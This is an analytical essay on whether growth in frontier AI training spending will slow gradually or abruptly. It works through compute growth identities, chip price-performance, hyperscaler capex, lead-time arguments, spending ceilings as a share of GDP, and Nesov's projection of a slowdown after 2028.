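# Gradual or abrupt slowdown in frontier AI training spending

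## How spending and chip prices combine into training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown by a factor of four to five each year, mostly because developers have increased their spending. Spending cannot keep growing this fast forever, and the effect on compute growth will depend on whether spending levels off gradually or abruptly.

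Spending may follow an S-curve, usually written as a logistic equation, growing almost exponentially at first and then ever more slowly toward a ceiling (the highest annual sum that developers reach or approach). It may instead have a kink, growing at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling and then staying flat. Or it may fall in a financing correction, when lenders or investors withdraw their money or charge more for it.

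A flat budget still buys more computing power every year because chip speeds rise faster than chip prices. This growth, called the residual growth rate, is usually estimated at 1.3 to 1.4 times a year.

### The growth identity

A training system consists of the chips, networking, buildings and power equipment on which a developer trains one frontier model. Four quantities fix how much training compute it delivers:

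training compute = hardware spending × peak operations per second per dollar × utilization × run length in seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training software uses. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models, estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or nearly 9 × 10^10 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A developer running a billion dollars' worth of those chips for 100 days at 40 percent utilization would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

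Now divide this year's product by last year's. Each quantity turns into a growth factor, where 1.4x means a rise of 40 percent:

compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth × utilization growth × run-length growth

Price-performance is computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Utilization cannot pass 100 percent, and developers cannot lengthen their training runs indefinitely, so over many years the growth factors for utilization and run length approach 1, and growth in training compute comes mainly from spending and price-performance.

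A common starting point for spending is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024), which estimates what developers paid for hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. It found that the amortized cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Amortized cost includes only the share of the chips' cost that matches the share of their working life used by the training run. If spending keeps growing at 2.4x a year and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, training compute grows 2.4 × 1.4 = 3.36x a year. If spending stays flat, compute grows 1.4x a year.

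The amortized cost of a training run already accounts for its length, since a developer who keeps the same chips busy for twice as long pays for twice as many chip-hours. Adding a separate run-length factor to a compute estimate based on this cost would therefore count run length twice. The factor is needed when spending is measured by the purchase price of the training system.

The computing power of the systems used for frontier training runs has grown only about 2.4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The match with the cost figure is a coincidence. If total training compute grew 5x a year over the same period, longer runs and better utilization supplied the remaining factor of about two. If price-performance improved 1.4x a year, spending on the systems themselves would have needed to rise only about 1.7x a year.

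### Measured growth, and why logarithms

Estimates of the growth in training compute depend on which models count and from what year. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline rate of 4.4x a year, although its regression on 428 models gives 4.7x (90 percent interval 4.3x to 5.2x). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 4.1x a year since 2010 and attributes the growth mainly to larger machines, the biggest of which now hold more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports 5x a year.

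All of these exceed the 3.36x of the worked example. Using the top of the cost interval closes part of the gap, since 2.9 × 1.4 gives 4.1x. Newer estimates close the rest. Epoch AI now has training costs rising 3.5x a year and price-performance 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x, very close to the measured 5x. This agreement suggests the calculations are consistent, but it is weak confirmation, because one institute produced all three numbers and analysts derive cost estimates partly from the same hardware data as compute estimates.

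Because growth factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them by their logarithms, which add. Compute grows by a factor of 3.36 a year while spending grows and by 1.4 a year afterwards. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 0.526 and 0.146, so a tenfold increase in compute takes 1 / 0.526 = 1.9 years in the first case and 1 / 0.146 = 6.8 years in the second, about 3.6 times as long. Dividing 3.36 by 1.4 understates the slowdown, giving a factor of 2.4, while dividing the 236 percent annual rise by the 40 percent rise overstates it, giving 5.9.

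In logarithms, spending contributes 0.380 of the 0.526, so 72 percent of the growth in training compute would be lost if spending stopped growing. With the dashboard's figures, the wait for a tenfold increase would then lengthen from 1.4 years to 5.8, a factor of four. This slowdown is sharper than in the example, even though the residual rate is higher, because compute was growing faster beforehand.

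### Three budgets with different growth rates

"AI spending" can mean the cost of one training run, a developer's annual compute bill, or the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. These differ in size and grow at different rates.

**The cost of one training run** is the spending measure most closely tied to training compute, and the hardest to observe. The latest estimate of its growth, on Epoch AI's dashboard, is 3.5x a year. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch AI's model database to track the most expensive run on record, shows slower growth. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, which works out to about 2x a year. But the series includes only models with a cost estimate, so it stays flat if a developer trains something larger and discloses nothing. It is better read as a lower bound than as evidence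 of a slowdown.

A developer's yearly compute bill also covers experiments, abandoned runs and inference (answering users' requests). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's bill exceeded the $8.945 billion total for the first half of the year, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

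A developer's compute bill can also rise because prices rise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, compute under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, reports that rental prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent so far that year. If a developer's bill quadruples while hourly prices rise 30 percent, it gets about 3.1 times as many hours on the same kind of chip. Price-performance can therefore get worse for a while for a company that rents, even as chips improve.

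**Hyperscaler capex** is what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the cash payments for property and equipment in the companies' regulatory filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found growth of about 70 percent a year. Under a broader definition that adds new finance leases, the five companies spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extended the trend to $770 billion for 2026, while noting that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth.

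The trend has held up well so far. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, and puts their full-year guidance at $720 to $740 billion. Oracle would need to add only $30 to $50 billion for the five to reach $770 billion, if we ignore some differences in how the companies define capex.

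The growth identity also works for the industry as a whole. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7x a year by price-performance growth of 1.49x a year gives 2.5x, the same annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips. Because capex also pays for things other than AI chips, the data don't justify expecting so close a match.

The compute used in training runs has grown about 5x a year, while hardware purchases grow 2.5x. Training compute can grow faster than purchases because a developer can give a larger share of its yearly compute to a single run, and developers as a group can take up more of the world's compute stock, which is all the AI computing capacity installed and working at one time. A single run's share can also fall if serving customers uses up the new capacity. The timing of payments matters too. A cloud company pays for a data center while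 building it, which takes about two years at the gigawatt scale, whereas the developer that rents it pays over the years of use.

Frontier labs cannot increase their share of the world's compute indefinitely, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, though it calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. If the two start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Their growth has to fall to the industry's rate before their share reaches 100 percent, unless the industry speeds up. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, total AI capex would need to more than double every year, from a level that may already be around $1 trillion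 in 2027.

Growth in frontier training compute can slow considerably even while hyperscalers report record spending. The cost of training runs is now rising 3.5x a year. If it could rise only as fast as capex, at 1.7x a year, training compute would grow about 2.5x a year instead of 5x, and each tenfold increase would take 2.5 years instead of 1.4.

### How fast chips get cheaper

Analysts cannot yet measure the residual growth rate directly because frontier spending has not stayed flat for long enough, so they infer it from chip prices and specifications.

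Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by about 1.37x a year over the long run, with a 90 percent interval of 1.30 to 1.45. The estimate uses the release prices of leading data-center GPUs. Epoch AI prices each GPU as an eighth of a complete eight-GPU server, to include the cost of the server and the connections between chips, and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The familiar "30 percent a year", as in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), is a rounded figure of the same kind. Such trends include each chip model at its release date, regardless of how many units developers bought.

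The newer series follows the money. For every quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI adds up the computing performance of all AI chips sold and divides it by everything buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

A trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Without the inflation adjustment, the factor is 1.45, which is the relevant one for a budget that is flat in nominal dollars.

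The estimates of 1.37 and 1.49 differ in method in several ways. The newer series covers less than three years, a period with one big product change, the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Its prices are for the bare chip or module, without the server. It also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, priced at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, so these chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

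The fitted rate also depends on how performance per dollar changed between the first and last quarters. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second over those two and three-quarter years, which is only 1.40x a year. The fitted rate is higher because performance per dollar dipped in 2023, when the expensive H100 came to dominate sales, and then rose steeply.

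But the short window probably isn't the full explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, which also works out to about 1.49x a year. The comparison covers only two chips, and the P100 lacked tensor cores, the specialized circuits that later sped up AI arithmetic. Still, it suggests that the choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of years.

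Chip performance is hard to measure. According to Epoch AI, raw operations per second have risen only around 20 percent a year, and tensor cores and shorter number formats account for the rest of the performance gains. An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 counted 32-bit operations, a longer format than the ones newer AI chips are built for. The purchase series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the length gets the same score. But a developer that learns to train in shorter formats gets more operations for its money, so its training compute can grow faster than the purchase series implies.

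The cost of everything around the chips may have the opposite effect. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI, and the rest goes to things like buildings, cooling and power. Computing power per dollar improves as fast for the whole training system as for the chips alone only if each unit of computing power also needs less and less of these other things.

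| Price-performance growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Years for a tenfold increase at flat spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30x | Long-run estimate, low end | 8.8 |
| 1.37x | Long-run estimate, central | 7.3 |
| 1.45x | Long-run estimate, high end | 6.2 |
| 1.36x | Purchases since 2023, low end | 7.5 |
| 1.49x | Purchases since 2023, central | 5.8 |
| 1.66x | Purchases since 2023, high end | 4.5 |

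The two intervals overlap between 1.36 and 1.45, so the estimates do not contradict each other. A residual rate of 1.4x lies inside both and remains a reasonable figure for calculation. The lower end of the usual 1.3x to 1.4x range is now less well supported, because 1.3x is at the very edge of the long-run interval and outside the newer one. A range of 1.3x to 1.5x, weighted toward the middle, fits the evidence better.

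Performance per dollar grew unevenly, so none of these rates describes a typical year. It rose just 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most spending moved to Blackwell chips. If budgets had been flat, the computing power developers bought would have barely grown in the first period but grown rapidly in the second.

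## Smooth flattening toward a ceiling

The logistic equation behind the S-curve is:

S′ = k(1 − S/K)S

S is annual spending, S′ is how fast it is rising, and K is the ceiling. The constant k is the growth rate that spending would have if the ceiling were infinitely far away. It is a continuous rate, so spending that grows 2.4x a year has k = ln 2.4, or about 0.88. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate at any moment:

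S′/S = k(1 − S/K)

The bracket is the share of the ceiling that developers have not yet used. At 10 percent of the ceiling, spending grows at 90 percent of its full rate, and at 50 percent of the ceiling, it grows at half its full rate. The growth rate therefore falls from the start, but spending keeps rising, and the yearly increase in dollars gets bigger until spending reaches half the ceiling.

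| Spending as a share of the ceiling | Growth at that moment, as a yearly factor | Rise in dollars a year, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.38x | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.20x | 7.9% |
| 25% | 1.93x | 16.4% |
| 50% | 1.55x | 21.9% |
| 75% | 1.24x | 16.4% |
| 90% | 1.09x | 7.9% |

When spending reaches half its ceiling, it is rising by more dollars a year than ever before, but its annual growth has already slowed from 2.4x to 1.55x. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, training compute would then grow 2.2x a year instead of 3.36x.

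Spending can flatten smoothly and still do so quickly. It rises from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling in 4.4/k years, which is five years if it initially grows 2.4x a year and about eight if it initially grows 1.7x a year, the rate for hyperscaler capex.

The equation describes a slowdown without explaining it. A company with enough money could keep increasing its spending at the full rate until it reached the ceiling, so an argument for an S-curve depends on something slowing that growth earlier.

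### Staged investment and lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed such a mechanism in 2025. Their argument starts with investors' uncertainty about returns. Scaling compute a thousandfold would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and the second phase of Colossus, Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. If investors paid for the whole increase at once and the returns were disappointing, they would have spent trillions of dollars on it.

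A leap of this kind is nonetheless optimal in some economic models. In one of them, GATE, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho instead expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time, checking the returns on each increase before funding the next.

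How soon they can look depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project for a new AI model to deploying the model. Bigger projects run into slower kinds of work:

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
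| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold rise in scale adds about a year. A straight line fitted to the midpoints of all six rows also gives one year, but without the last row it gives only 0.8 years. Elsewhere in the essay, they treat eight months as the central figure and four months as plausible. The last row probably deserves less weight for a single developer, because a chipmaker like TSMC builds a factory for many customers and does not wait for one lab's funding round.

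If investors wait for results before funding each larger step, and those results take longer to arrive each time, the steps move further apart and growth slows. Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If lead times lengthen, the date moves to around 2035, and average growth over the decade drops to roughly 1.5x a year.

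Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so one extra year per tenfold increase would explain less than two years of the five-year delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating from one stage to the next, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that each stage waits for the one before.

Edelman and Ho apply the argument mainly to a developer's total stock of compute. They thought labs could keep raising training compute 5x a year for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027, by giving training a larger share of that stock.

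### How fast builders have actually moved

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors see a model's economic value before it is deployed. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and robots might one day speed up construction. Their most concrete counterexample is Colossus. xAI built its first phase, with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

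xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since built a much larger site nearby. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began at the end of February 2025. By mid-June 2026 the site had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, at a cost of $35.8 billion. That took less than 16 months, at a scale where Edelman and Ho's table allows two to three years.

The estimated lead times were too long for xAI, but the estimate of how lead times grow with scale fits surprisingly well, although two sites from one company are weak evidence. Colossus 2 has about eleven times the computing power of the first phase of Colossus and took nearly a year longer to build.

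SpaceX could start learning about returns before the 16 months were up, because a quarter of the present capacity came online within eight months, in October 2025. Capacity had doubled by April 2026 and doubled again by June. When a site opens in phases like this, the time to the first results depends much more on the size of the first phase than on the size of the whole project.

Speed also depended on avoiding the wait for grid power. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the national average wait for power is four years. That wait is longer than anything in Edelman and Ho's table except a new chip factory. xAI installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A builder without that option could face longer delays than those in the table.

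A lab can skip construction by leasing a site that someone else has already built. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the older Colossus site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* values at $12.9 billion. The limit for renting in the table is $30 million. But a lease only moves existing chips from one user to another, so lead times still limit the industry as a whole even when they no longer limit a particular lab.

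The evidence on whether investors commit in stages is mixed. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana first appears in Epoch AI's site timelines in December 2024, when the largest data center in the world had the power of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. If Meta planned for anything like that size from the start, it skipped the tenfold stage, although plans for a site can also grow after construction begins. OpenAI behaved more like the cautious investor in the theory. It pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI cites as proof that plans can change even after construction begins. The expansion still went ahead with Microsoft as its owner and user, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not remove the capacity.

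If longer lead times were already slowing the largest projects, the size of the largest site should be growing more slowly. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. A pause now seems likely, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, published in June 2026, forecasts that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth should return to its trend. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be only about 2.2x a year, partly because Colossus 2 arrived ahead of the trend. Hyperion will have taken roughly three years to reach record size, compared with 16 months for Colossus 2, which fits the idea that larger sites need more time.

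Industry-wide totals do not yet show a clear flattening. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The earlier figure reflects a surge of buying after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

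In *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) assume in their base case that bottlenecks delay projects without shrinking the overall build-out. They see a greater danger if many projects stall at once, because investors may then doubt that revenue will arrive in time, and may cut their plans. They thought the industry was closer to the base case in the spring of 2026, though with little buffer.

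A government could override investors' caution. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate what would happen if the United States spent about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion, on AI each year, the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo program. After three years, this would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, thousands of times the compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. They estimate that power would not be the obstacle, because the 7.4 gigawatts needed is less than the gas-fired capacity that US companies already planned to install in 2027. But even a government would have to wait for the smaller experiments that developers usually run before a very large training run, since more money does little to shorten the series.

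Private spending has since passed the Apollo-sized budget in this scenario. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts $581 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026, more than twice that budget. A state project of that size would now affect scaling mainly by pooling the compute that companies hold separately, which Berg and Ho think would bring scaling forward by about a year.

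The evidence from 2026 supports Edelman and Ho's argument that larger sites take longer to build. There is less support for their claim that investors wait for each stage to pay off, since companies open sites in phases, rent from each other and start the next project before the last one has finished. Lead times could plausibly cause some slowing, but probably less than a five-year delay.

### How high the ceiling might be

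Lead times slow the rise in spending but don't stop it, so something else must set the ceiling, K. Forecasters usually express K as a share of GDP.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a widely read model of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that the computation for the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that the cost would double about every two years. She based the doubling time on what companies could afford. The large AI companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so a single run costing a few hundred billion dollars seemed possible by 2040.

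Cotra derived the ceiling from past megaprojects:

1. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program suggested that a government could spend about 0.75 percent of GDP a year for around four years.
2. Because transformative AI would be worth more than either, she raised this to 1 percent a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total.
3. She assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1 percent of one year's GDP for the run.

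Cotra applied this to the largest national economy and assumed the economy grows 3 percent a year, so the ceiling also rises slowly. With US GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, the ceiling began at around $210 billion. If spending doubled every two years without slowing, it would meet the ceiling around 2042, at roughly $400 billion. She also drew the curve on a logarithmic scale. Growth then slows according to how many doublings remain before the ceiling, so the curve starts to bend earlier than in the logistic equation above.

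The historical precedents are somewhat lower than her ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) finds that the first two programs each peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. The Apollo figure excludes the rest of NASA, while Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent covers the whole agency. NASA's total budget that year was 1.5 times Apollo's, so this explains only about half of the difference between the two figures.

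These programs are also poor models for an S-curve. Funding for both rose and then fell rapidly, because each had a single goal and lost its purpose once that goal was reached. They give some indication of how much a country will pay at the peak, but not of whether spending would stay there.

A ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP may be too high for a single training run, because governments may never help fund one and few companies could spend that much of a nation's output by themselves. It could also be too low, because the companies involved sell to the whole world, and world GDP is about four times that of the United States. Tying the ceiling to world GDP would allow spending to double two more times, which would take four more years at Cotra's pace.

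Goldman Sachs compares industry-wide AI investment with investment in earlier technologies that spread through the entire economy, which peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* names the railroads, the electrification of the 1920s and the dot-com era of the late 1990s as the cases behind the range. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to reach 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026, 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028, so growth in the share would slow from 39 percent in 2027 to 12 percent in 2028.

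This range and Cotra's ceiling measure very different things, though the percentages look alike. One percent of US GDP is now about $320 billion, so a single training run at Cotra's ceiling would cost more than half of what the whole industry is investing in the United States this year.

AI investment's current share of GDP is uncertain. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates it at about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, less than half of Goldman's figure for the year. Juniewicz works mainly from national statistics on computers and data center construction, and counts computer spending only to the extent that it exceeds its earlier trend. Goldman adds up capex for individual companies, using projections and media reports. It counts all capex by private AI companies, but only the part above the 2022 level for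 the others. Rising spending during the year explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

On Goldman's figures, a logistic path is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the bottom of the historical range, 2 percent of GDP. US investment, at 1.8 percent, would already be at 90 percent of that ceiling and should barely be growing, but capex at the four largest spenders rose 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If US investment kept growing 1.7x a year while nominal GDP grew 5 percent, it would reach the top of the range, 5 percent of GDP, in about two years.

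The height of the ceiling has a modest effect on when spending flattens. In the logistic equation, multiplying the ceiling K by m delays the late part of the curve by (ln m)/k years. At the growth rate of hyperscaler capex, raising the ceiling from 2 to 5 percent of GDP delays the flattening by only 1.7 years, because fast growth quickly uses up the extra room.

### Goldman's baseline to 2031

Lee and Greenbaum give a year-by-year path for spending on chips, data centers and power. It follows the upper half of an S-curve and totals about $7.6 trillion over six years.

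| Year | AI capex, billions of dollars | Growth over the year before | Chips and servers only, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 765 | – | 494 |
| 2027 | 1,011 | 1.32x | 661 |
| 2028 | 1,220 | 1.21x | 808 |
| 2029 | 1,392 | 1.14x | 934 |
| 2030 | 1,579 | 1.13x | 1,073 |
| 2031 | 1,636 | 1.04x | 1,127 |

In the baseline, spending more than doubles while its annual growth falls from 32 percent to 4 percent. This is fairly close to a logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls linearly as spending rises. A logistic fit to the four yearly steps up to 2030 gives a ceiling of about $1.9 trillion. It also gives growth of about 1.6x a year when spending is far below the ceiling, near the 1.7x measured for hyperscaler capex. On this fit, spending would pass the curve's midpoint between 2026 and 2027, but four data points cannot rule out other shapes.

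Much of the shape comes from the model's inputs. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue and assume Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on computing hardware every year. They then add buildings at a fixed $15 million per megawatt and power at a fixed $2,500 per kilowatt, using the same Nvidia chip as the standard throughout. Spending on data centers and power therefore largely follows the estimates for Nvidia, so its flattening is not separate evidence of a slowdown.

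The last step, a rise of exactly 5 percent in spending on chips and servers in 2031, appears to be an assumption, since a note to the chart specifies 5 percent annual growth in compute spending past the projection period. Including that year in the fit lowers the estimated ceiling only from $1.9 trillion to about $1.8 trillion. The flattening before 2031 reflects what analysts expected Nvidia to sell as of early March 2026. Lee and Greenbaum describe the whole exercise as a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

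Expectations have already risen above the baseline. In August 2026, economists at the same bank put global AI investment at $1 trillion for the year, which the baseline doesn't reach until 2027. Goldman Sachs also projected that global AI investment would reach 1.4 percent of world GDP in 2028, or roughly $1.7 trillion if the world economy grows 5 percent a year in nominal terms. That is slightly more than the baseline's figure for 2031. Part of the gap exists because the two estimates count different things, but the bank's strategists have warned that consensus projections for 2027 are probably still too low.

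## Full growth until a sharp stop

A kink is an exponential path with a fixed ceiling:

S(t) = min(S₀e^(kt), K)

S₀ is today's spending. As in the logistic equation, k is the full growth rate and K is the ceiling. If spending grows 2.4x a year, it reaches 42 percent of the ceiling one year before the stop and 50 percent nine and a half months before. Spending is still growing 2.4x a year on both dates, so the growth rate doesn't show that the stop is near.

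A steep S-curve is something else. Raising k makes the whole curve unfold faster, but at half the ceiling spending still grows at only half its full rate. To resemble a kink, the curve has to start slowing later. A generalized logistic equation achieves this with an exponent, n:

S′ = k(1 − (S/K)^n)S

With n = 1, this is the ordinary S-curve. As n rises, the bend gets sharper and moves closer to the ceiling. The table shows the yearly growth factor at each point, for spending that initially grows 2.4x a year.

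| Spending as a share of the ceiling | S-curve (n = 1) | n = 5 | n = 20 | Kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.55x | 2.33x | 2.40x | 2.40x |
| 75% | 1.24x | 1.95x | 2.39x | 2.40x |
| 90% | 1.09x | 1.43x | 2.16x | 2.40x |
| 100% | 1.00x | 1.00x | 1.00x | 1.00x |

At 75 percent of the ceiling, a kinked path has less than four months of growth left. Companies report capex quarterly, so the first clearly slower figure would appear at about the time growth stopped, and nobody could tell a true kink from a curve with n = 20.

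### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov worked out how an abrupt slowdown in spending growth would affect training compute in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He started from the largest training systems of 2022 and 2024 and the one he expected in 2026, then extended the trend.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost of the system | FLOP in one training run |
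|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | Projection | – | $770 billion | – |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost grows 2.35x a year, and the rest of the growth comes from cheaper computing power. An H100 cost about $45,000, including its share of the building, network and power equipment. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 and is 2.5 times as fast, so computing power per dollar improves 1.42x a year. Together, the two rates give 3.3x a year, which is lower than 3.55x because the cost figures cover only the second half of the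 period, when computing power grew a little more slowly.

Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible. He thought a $770 billion system in 2030 probably couldn't happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stops rising at $140 billion, training systems grow only at the residual rate, which he puts at 1.4x a year. They would have grown about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the same growth again would take about 22 years, until 2050.

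Nesov bases his ceiling on revenue. In the comments, he used today's technology giants to estimate that a company can earn around $100 billion a year from something mildly useful to everyone in the world, enough to fund a $200 billion project every two years. If AI gets much better, the relevant market becomes some share of the world's jobs, worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Spending could be growing at the same rate toward either ceiling.

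One commenter thought 1.4x was too low. The commenter calculated compute from the supply side by multiplying the output of chips by their performance per unit of area and by the share of the world's chips in one training run. Once that share stops growing, output might rise 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, or 1.56x combined. The commenter attributed part of the difference to chip designers' profit margins, which should collapse when investment slows, letting the same budget buy more chips.

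Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60 percent of a training system's cost. Eliminating them would increase the compute that a budget buys by a factor of 2.5, but only once, shortening the 22 years by 2.8. If margins fell before 2029, the gain would add to the boom and increase the contrast with the following decades. He later put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data center's cost, which would mean that eliminating it saves less than a year. He also didn't think the world's chip supply could determine the size of a single system when one company's money is the limit.

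Nesov's and the commenter's estimates nevertheless ended up close. Nesov allowed that the largest AI companies of 2050 would be richer than those of 2028, which brought the end of the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. That corresponds to growth of about 1.55x a year, with investment growing 1.1x and price-performance 1.4x. The commenter's 1.56x likewise assumes a budget that rises by about 10 percent a year, so it is not a competing estimate of the residual growth rate. Even at that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years, nearly three times as long as the first. Nesov also doubted that investment would rise so steadily, and expected a slump in the early 2030s before faster growth from a lower level.

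### How the premises have held up

Nesov's forecast of computing power for 2026 was accurate, although a different company reached that level first. In his units, the 1.1 million H100 equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 2 perform 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second, the figure he expected from Abilene.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, more than the $22 to $28 billion Nesov expected. Cost has grown 2.8x a year from the $4.5 billion midpoint for 2024, while price-performance has grown only about 1.2x a year. The two cost estimates come from different analysts and may not cover the same equipment, so they can't establish a trend. But if cost kept growing 2.8x a year, the 2028 system would cost about $285 billion, twice Nesov's figure.

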